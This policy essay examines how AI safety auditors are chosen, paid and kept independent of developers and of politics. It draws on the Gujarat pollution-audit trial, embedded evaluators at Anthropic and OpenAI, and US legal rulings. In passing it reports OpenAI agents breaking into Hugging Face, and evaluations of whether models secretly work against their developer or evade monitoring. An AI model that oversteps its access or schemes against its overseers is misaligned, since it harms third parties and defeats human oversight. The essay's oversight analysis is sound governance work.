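Thresholds should follow risk as closely as the evidence allows. Compute can serve as a first filter because it is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model. A regulator could then add smaller models that show specified dangerous capabilities and exempt large ones that do not. Revenue could determine whether a company gets help paying for an audit, without excusing a dangerous model from examination. A power to adjust thresholds in both directions would fix the one-way rule in the FRONTIER Act, but an official could misuse it for political ends by lowering a threshold to reach a disliked company. Such targeting would be harder if regulators had to publish capability criteria, explain each change in writing and apply it to every company in the same position.

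Review dates give legislators a chance to correct mistakes in the law. Illinois requires its emergency agency to recommend any updates to the law each year, starting in January 2029, a year after the first audit duties begin. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review its framework rules every year. Reviewers should check whether auditors found serious problems, whether companies fixed them and whether any dangerous models fell outside the thresholds. An automatic expiry date would be riskier than a compulsory review, because a company that wants to be rid of the law would only need to delay the renewal vote.

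## Choosing and paying the auditors

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both leave developers to hire and pay their own auditors. This gives an auditor who wants to keep the contract a reason to be lenient, even if the legislature has drafted good standards.

### The price of a strict report

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. A strict report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, so it would cost the auditor an expected $5 million. If the auditor writes a lenient report instead, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out, and discovery would cost $20 million in fines and lost business. The expected loss from leniency is therefore $1 million, which leaves the auditor $4 million better off than a strict report would.

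More generally, leniency is more profitable for the auditor when p × D is less than F, where p is the chance of detection, D is the penalty and F is the profit the auditor expects to lose by being strict. Raising the chance of detection to 30% would reverse the result, because the expected penalty would be $6 million. A penalty of more than $100 million would also reverse it, but a small auditor would go bankrupt before paying that much. If someone other than the developer assigned the auditor, F would fall towards zero and even a 5% chance of detection might be enough to deter leniency.

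F also includes anything else the auditor wants from the developer. If the auditor earned another $10 million a year from consulting work for the same company, and stood to lose both contracts, F would rise to $30 million. A $20 million penalty could not outweigh that even if detection were certain.

Real penalties can be far smaller. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Scholl notes that accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of $745,000. The calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, which restrain many auditors, but it also leaves out self-deception. An auditor who hopes to keep a client may sincerely read ambiguous evidence in the client's favour, and a penalty for lying will not deter someone who believes the report.

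### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran the experiment with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, certain polluting plants had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their air and water pollution and reported the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

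The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system for two years. The other 240 carried on as before. The reform had these parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so no plant could shop around.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, whatever they reported.
- Independent technical teams revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
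- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the reform, which suggests that the arrangement mattered more than individual character.

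At the end of the trial, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed audit system than at the others. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Because the reforms were tested as a package, we cannot tell from the trial how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks or central payment. The package would also be harder to apply to AI. A technician can repeat a dust measurement in an afternoon, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. With so few, an auditor who offends one may soon need it as a customer, an employer or a source of access to models. Random assignment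 would therefore remove less of F than it did in Gujarat, and the scheme would have to rely more on back-checks.

### Rating agencies, Arthur Andersen and Boeing

Competition between auditors makes matters worse when the client chooses the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade packages of mortgage loans. Scholl writes that if an agency's employee refused to give a package the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The US government officially recognized the agencies, but the banks still paid them.

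Arthur Andersen's collapse shows that an enormous penalty does not deter an auditor who thinks detection unlikely. The firm lost its clients and effectively ceased to exist after the Enron scandal. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to make detection more likely. The board inspects the auditors of listed companies and is funded mainly by a levy on those companies. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors hires them, and the law bans auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls.

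The US Federal Aviation Administration authorised Boeing employees to certify parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf, including parts of the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Boeing employees who did this work had excellent access to engineering decisions but too little independence, because Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in its final report on the aircraft, cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of these employees said they had experienced undue pressure. Anyone who checks an AI developer from inside its offices faces the same danger.

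### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the funding should eventually be pooled or come from government. The two companies also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Its purpose is to promote business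 use of Anthropic's products. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict of interest.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on what independence requires. As AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports, they asked that frontier developers not own or govern evaluators, that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with those developers, and that no payment depend on the findings. Accenture appears not to meet the second condition.

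Accenture's size may not be enough to keep it independent of Anthropic. Andersen was also large, and the $52 million Enron paid it in 2000 for auditing and other services was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But the partners who handled the Enron account, including the audit, had much more at stake than the firm did.

The evaluation non-profit METR avoids the fee problem by refusing payment from AI companies and their executives. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. Refusing fees makes F smaller, but METR still needs access that only developers can give, so the threat of losing it remains. METR has disclosed, NPR reports, that access to unreleased models and free use of companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It has also disclosed that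 it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with such staff. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees.

On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations on November 16, and the terms differ widely.

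| Evaluator and developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Narrow scope; Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves which staff they can speak to freely |
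| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

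Critics contrasted OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. The researcher Sydney Von Arx said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four had access to the company's internal messaging system. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the assessment teams. OpenAI told NPR that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors may ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

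The blogger thezvi's more basic criticism, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The projects usefully evaluate models and tests, but a company could pass all of them while ignoring its published framework. The Illinois audits will check whether companies follow their frameworks.

### Who decides what the public reads

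A developer that cannot choose its evaluator can still protect itself by controlling publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, so a tester who found a dangerous flaw before release needed the company's permission to describe it. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy and never made payment depend on results.

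Both companies sought significant control over publication in the autumn of 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then became more flexible and created three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without it, though Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which they can dispute in public without revealing what was redacted. METR is in the top tier, and Anthropic says that it cannot veto METR's findings. In November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, which NPR reports alarmed people in the field. A company with a veto might have blocked that assessment, but its publication doesn't prove that the terms will hold when findings are more damaging.

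According to thezvi, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

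Requiring confirmation protects readers from office gossip, but it works least well where the public most needs help, since an employee may know that managers ignored a warning even though no document records it. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, but readers would have to guess how serious the statement was. A neutral adjudicator with access to the underlying material would judge such statements better than either side.

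A company that can delay publication of an audit can also, in effect, veto it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit. A fixed deadline, with extensions only for a stated danger, would stop a company from postponing publication until people lost interest.

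### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the week before they went public on October 8, 2026. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

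The researchers called the reasons for their dismissal pretexts. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's reporting, Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Wang said the company dismissed her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

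OpenAI denied that safety advocacy played any part in the firings. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. It told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to embed outside assessors.

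The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not disclosed the conduct behind the dismissals, and employees' privacy is a respectable reason for not doing so. Dismissing several people close to an embarrassing investigation could be retaliation, but it could also happen because a single inquiry found that they had broken the same rule. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees who mishandled similar information but had no connection to outside evaluators. An independent reviewer could examine those records in confidence and publish only a conclusion.

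The dismissals damage auditing either way. CNBC reports that Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. Employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator are safest saying nothing. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the dismissed researchers' request that OpenAI set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule protecting good-faith disclosure to an appointed evaluator would put little burden on the company and would make a pretextual dismissal harder to defend.

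### Four ways to select and pay

| Model | Who selects | Who pays | What a lenient auditor stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays | The developer | The developer | Reputation, and a fine if someone detects the leniency |
| Licensed IVOs | The developer, from a government list | The developer | Its licence |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, from willing insurers | The developer, through premiums | Its own capital, when claims arrive |
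| Public assignment | A public body, by lottery or published criteria | Developers together, through a levy | Future assignments, or pay linked to accuracy |

Audits can be arranged quickly when the company pays the auditor directly. Developers could sign contracts with METR and Accenture within weeks, while Congress was still discussing a bill. The companies also know which systems need attention. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and that only legal mandates would change this. A legislature could let developers keep paying their auditors but limit their influence over them. Independent directors could choose the auditor for a fixed term, the law could forbid the auditor and the developer from doing other business together, and a developer that dismissed an auditor early could be required to publish the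 reason and the auditor's reply. These measures come mostly from financial auditing, and they work best when a body like the PCAOB also inspects the auditors.

Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be licensed by the government. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. Governments would set the safety outcomes they wanted and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways to achieve those outcomes, and could lose their licences if they failed. The non-profit Fathom turned a related idea into model legislation. In Scholl's account, Fathom's version is voluntary, gives certified developers partial protection from liability, and leaves out the power to impose meaningful penalties that Hadfield and Clark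 would give private regulators.

The idea has moved quickly into law. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. CNBC reports that California's governor signed bills in September 2026 on a framework for IVOs and a register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed both. Fathom also helped draft the FRONTIER Act. A scheme that developers support can still be a good one, but legislators should ask whether companies would still support it if they could not choose their verifier.

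Scholl thinks IVOs would repeat the history of the rating agencies. Each would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost, because a stricter one would lose customers. Buyers of AI might not punish a lax verifier either, since strangers would bear much of the harm from a disaster. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, shares part of this worry. He told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. His answer is to license them, but a licence deters leniency only if the government can detect it before a disaster and is willing to revoke the licence. With two or three IVOs in the market, closing one might leave developers with nobody to certify them. Scholl observes that governments have declined to destroy large accounting firms for much the same reason.

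Random assignment would remove the verifier's need to please the developer. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science of testing. The second year in Gujarat suggests that the regulator could preserve competition by paying more to auditors whose findings held up in back-checks, or by giving them more assignments. Auditors would then compete for the regulator's business by being accurate.

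An essay in AI Frontiers, also published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that overlooks a danger must pay the resulting claims, so it has a reason to inspect carefully, charge reckless developers more and refuse to cover the worst. Insurers have inspected factory boilers on this basis since the nineteenth century.

Insurance works less well for the largest disasters, because an insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay. Suppose a precaution costing $50 million would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, saving society an expected $500 million a year. An insurer whose policy paid at most $2 billion would save only $10 million a year, so it would not insist on the precaution. Insurers also have little history from which to price such events, and they compete for customers as auditors do. Adding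 layers of insurance would partly address these problems. American nuclear operators buy private insurance and must contribute to a common pool if an accident exceeds it, which gives each a stake in the safety of the others. They also have a public regulator, and AI insurance would need one for risks beyond the policy limit. Insurance looks much stronger for frequent, measurable harms.

Under public assignment, developers would pay a levy and a public body would choose the auditors. A levy of 0.05% on $200 billion of combined AI spending would raise $100 million a year, enough for 25 audits at $4 million each. No auditor's fee would depend on one developer's goodwill. This model is the closest of the four to the Gujarat reform and has the best experimental support.

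The weakness of having a public body assign auditors and pay them from a levy is that it moves the power to choose auditors from the company to the state. A minister who controlled assignments could send a hostile auditor to a critic and a friendly one to a donor. A lottery among all auditors who met published technical criteria would leave less room for this, if courts could review exclusions from the list. A statutory formula for the levy would stop officials from underfunding the scheme. Because a single lottery could assign a specialist in biological weapons to a cybersecurity audit, the body should run a separate draw for each specialty.

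Public assignment with back-checks is the most promising model for compulsory audits. Embedded evaluators chosen by the developer can also be useful, because they learn things that an auditor who visits once a year would miss. But a government should not accept their reports in place of an audit by someone the developer did not choose.

### Too few auditors, and where they work next

Every model needs qualified people, and there are very few. Freedman told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The shortage already affects the quality of the work. SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The METR and Redwood investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack had six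 days on site in total, and Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they had to delegate heavily to AI agents with worse judgment than human researchers.

Strict rules on independence would shrink this pool further. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. A rule against every past connection might exclude everyone who has seen a frontier model being trained. It makes more sense to ban current financial interests, require disclosure of past ones and bar people from auditing systems they helped to build. Training grants and steady public contracts would enlarge the pool, but not within a year or two.

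Future jobs are harder to police than past ones, and an evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason to be lenient with it now. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle US charges that it had, among other things, used leaked information about which of its audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) planned to inspect. Such inspections do little good if the auditor knows in advance which audits will be checked. Former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired took part in the scheme, and one of the leakers still worked at the board and was seeking a job at KPMG.

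A developer can also buy an evaluator outright. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but no plausible fine could outweigh an offer that large, so a rule on independence has to cover the sale of an evaluator as well as jobs for its staff.

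OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has section headings on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it has assessed. A one-year wait would remove most of the temptation to do the company a favour in return for a job, because the favour would be harder to time. A wait of several years would deter talented people from becoming auditors, unless the public body paid them during it.

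### Signs of a captured auditor

Outsiders can check auditors' contracts, publications and careers for signs of capture. Each sign below can have an innocent explanation, so several together should count for much more than one.

- The results are too tidy, as they were in Gujarat. An AI auditor whose clients repeatedly score just below a danger threshold, or who never reports a serious problem across many audits, deserves a back-check by another team.
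- The fee or the timetable could not cover the work. Compare the days and staff that the auditor had with what a published standard such as AEF-1 recommends.
- The auditor sells the developer something else, or the two share a commercial venture. If neither mentions it in announcing the audit, that is worse.
- The report does not say what the auditor asked for and failed to get. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* lists the unpublished material that METR saw, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of its report.
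- The conclusions soften between drafts without explanation. METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review of the Anthropic report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can judge the changes for themselves.
- A developer replaces an auditor soon after a critical report, and the successor finds nothing wrong with the same practices.
- Senior staff move to the developer within months of approving its safeguards.
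- Later incidents reveal weaknesses that the auditor had the access and time to find. A single miss may be bad luck, but an auditor that misses problems mainly at its best-paying clients probably has a different explanation.

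## Keeping government oversight bodies independent of politics

A public body may assign auditors, license verifiers, repeat auditors' tests and punish violations, so whoever controls it can choose which companies to treat harshly. In 2026 the United States divided such work among a small testing centre, a White House task force, federal prosecutors and a consumer protection agency. The president can dismiss the leaders of all four, directly or through a subordinate.

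### Five ways to control a public body

Politicians can influence a testing or enforcement body through its leaders, funding, reporting line, publications and power to open or close inquiries.

A president or minister could appoint an oversight body's director alone, or be required to choose from a shortlist drawn up by technical experts and win the legislature's approval. The law could allow dismissal at any time or only for causes such as neglect of duty. A fixed term adds little protection if the director can be dismissed at any time. A weaker safeguard than requiring cause is to make whoever dismisses a director publish the reason. This should not hinder justified dismissals.

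Politicians who set an oversight body's budget each year can use it to punish the body for unwelcome findings. Funding the body for several years at a time makes this harder, as does a formula-based levy on developers. If developers can negotiate the levy, however, they gain similar influence over the body.

An oversight body inside a government department usually reports to one political superior, who can filter what others hear. It could instead send its findings to the department and the legislature at the same time. Any reporting arrangement should be in writing so that a later reviewer can find out who gave an instruction.

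A minister or the director can decide whether to publish each report, or a statute can require every report to be published by a deadline. Some findings would help criminals and need to be redacted. A security official with no stake in the result is a safer choice to redact them than a political appointee.

Finally, career staff could open and close inquiries under published criteria, or a political appointee could decide. Closing an inquiry is easier to abuse than opening one because outsiders may never learn that the inquiry existed. Lau and colleagues summarise a New York Times investigation into how the US Commerce Department handled Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of smuggling chips. Megaspeed was a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. Commerce agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the department then handed it to the Justice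 Department. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure, and sending a case to prosecutors can mean that it has become more serious. A written explanation from the time of the transfer would help to show why the department made it.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mehta describes an earlier change of remit in 2025, when the centre turned towards standards and innovation and concentrated its tests on cyber, biological and chemical risks. An elected government may openly change a testing centre's priorities, but the events of 2026 are harder to judge.

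In April the centre's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Officials had a legitimate concern, since nobody should be in charge of testing a former employer's models, but there was a milder remedy. Mehta's proposed reporting system would let developers' staff serve in government working groups if they stayed out of matters involving their own company. A similar rule could have kept Burns away from Anthropic's models, though with so few frontier developers it would have removed much of his work.

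His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The administration did not disclose why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since. A centre with no permanent leader is poorly placed to resist pressure, even if a short tenure is only a stopgap.

The U.S. centre also has a small budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If an audit costs $4 million, that would pay for two and a half. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

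The centre had published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, although NDTV notes that it revealed little about its methods. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems. Staff departures, classified results or an order from superiors could each explain the change. No law required the centre to publish or give a reason, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

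In November two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. This would resemble the interference Whelan described at the FDA.

Others think that working more closely with the White House could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The centre's test results can protect people only if they reach decision-makers, and its distance from the White House has already kept it out of Gold Eagle, a programme the White House launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities.

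Both readings could be correct, because the centre might gain the president's attention while its staff became more careful about what they told him. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. The most worrying detail is that the reporting line is informal, since a written one would give the centre the same influence and leave a record. If the centre starts publishing again, and some of the results embarrass the White House or a company close to it, the favourable reading will be much more credible.

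### The Super Intelligence Force and the two enforcement agencies

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal work on AI. *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times) reports that it answers directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on October 15. This gives it until about February 12, 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI.

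The Super Intelligence Force will report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study AI risk but discussed no new laws or rules. It has also told developers to report incidents promptly.

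Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Without a statute of its own, it has to rely on the powers of the agencies whose leaders belong to it. Those leaders keep their other jobs:

| Leader | Other post | Role in the Force | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; jointly runs the group on the White House accord | Intelligence agencies can keep their reasons secret |
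| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Vice chair | His agency is investigating developers |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Vice chair; is building the system for reporting incidents | His department also buys AI |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair | He helped build a venture capital firm that invests in technology |

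Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* records that Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which manages more than $45 billion, and that Michael was chief business officer of Uber. Neither job is equivalent to working for a frontier developer, and Kupor does not run the government's model tests. Still, if past employment disqualified Burns, the public should know what Kupor and other officials with industry ties have sold and which decisions they will stay out of.

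On September 30, 2026, an official at the FTC, which protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An industry-wide inquiry raises less suspicion than one into a single critic of the government, but officials can still choose later which company to charge. Ferguson's two positions make that choice harder to trust. A developer discussing its safety commitments with the Force knows that Ferguson, one of the Force's vice chairs, can sue it through the FTC.

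The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on November 5. According to The National Law Review, its duties include coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, preventing conflicts between prosecutors' cases, recommending enforcement priorities and serving as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". At its request, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges or finalise a settlement.

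Coordination can spare companies five versions of the same demand. The notices do not appear to require the task force's approval, but lawyers writing in The National Law Review expect them to slow investigations and to give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. The notices also show a central office which cases are coming, so someone at the White House who wanted to help a donor or hurt a critic would have a single office to call.

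The simplest protection would be a written log, open to an inspector general, of every contact between the Force and an enforcement agency about a named company. Ferguson could also leave the room when the Force discusses a company under investigation. Secrecy may hinder both measures. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy.

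### Investigations by Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia, chip exports and the White House's ties to the industry. When someone on social media suggested "televised trials" of technology executives, Senator Ed Markey replied that Democrats would need "to plant new forests" for all their subpoenas. Executives who expect a subpoena can't tell whether he was joking.

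Some of these inquiries have an obvious public purpose. Suppose an AI chip maker's chief executive resigned after admitting to an affair with a suspected foreign intelligence asset, and the board reinstated him after the president lobbied it directly. Congress writes the export laws that govern the company's chips, so it would have good reason to ask why the president intervened.

Congressional committees cannot fine a company or take control of it, but they can demand its confidential documents, make them public and do lasting damage to its reputation. The Supreme Court held in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress has no power to expose people for the sake of exposure, but courts rarely look far into a committee's motives. An inquiry is more likely to be genuine if the committee names the legislation or spending it is considering, asks the same questions of companies friendly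 to the majority party, and lets minority members see the evidence.

Several committees may demand the same records. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a single select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. One panel would reduce duplication and could afford better technical staff, but it would also give a partisan chair more power.

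### What American law allows after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 90 years, Congress could try to protect a regulator by forbidding the president to dismiss its leaders without cause. The legal basis was *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a decision about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

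Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove those who exercise it for him. The FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies, judges cases in-house and sues, so protecting its commissioners from removal was unconstitutional. The Court overruled anything that remained of *Humphrey's Executor* beyond its remark about agencies with no executive power.

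*Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (National Law Review, 2026) lists other agencies whose protections are in doubt, according to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, two obvious models for an AI regulator. The Court left room for a possible exception for the Federal Reserve because it resembles the early national banks, a resemblance an AI regulator could hardly claim. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that, in a companion case, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor on the narrow ground that the administration had not let her argue her case.

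Technical staff may also be at risk of dismissal. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion used exceptionally broad language and made no exception for civil service protections, though other precedents still support them. Testers need those protections more than the director does, because they could otherwise be dismissed for an unwelcome result.

After the ruling, an AI law could give the president a power that Congress intended for an independent commission. When the Court strikes down a removal protection, it usually leaves the rest of the statute in force. Suppose Congress lets a new commission halt the training of dangerous models, and agrees to this only because the commissioners are independent. A court could strike down their removal protection but leave the commission's power in place, and the president would then control it. Congress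 could prevent this with a clause under which the power to halt training lapses, or requires a court's approval, if a court strikes down the protection.

Congress can also protect an agency's work without protecting its director from dismissal. It can require Senate confirmation and technical qualifications for the director, order the agency to publish results by a deadline, and let companies challenge its decisions in court. A president could still dismiss an honest director, but a successor who wanted to withhold a result would have to publicly miss a legal deadline.

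#### A testing body under Congress

The majority accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. It cited an earlier decision that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which a body that assists Congress can hold. A testing centre in the legislative branch could therefore probably examine models, report to Congress and publish its findings outside presidential control. It could not fine developers or order them to stop. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that Congress may not give the power to execute laws to an official whom Congress can remove.

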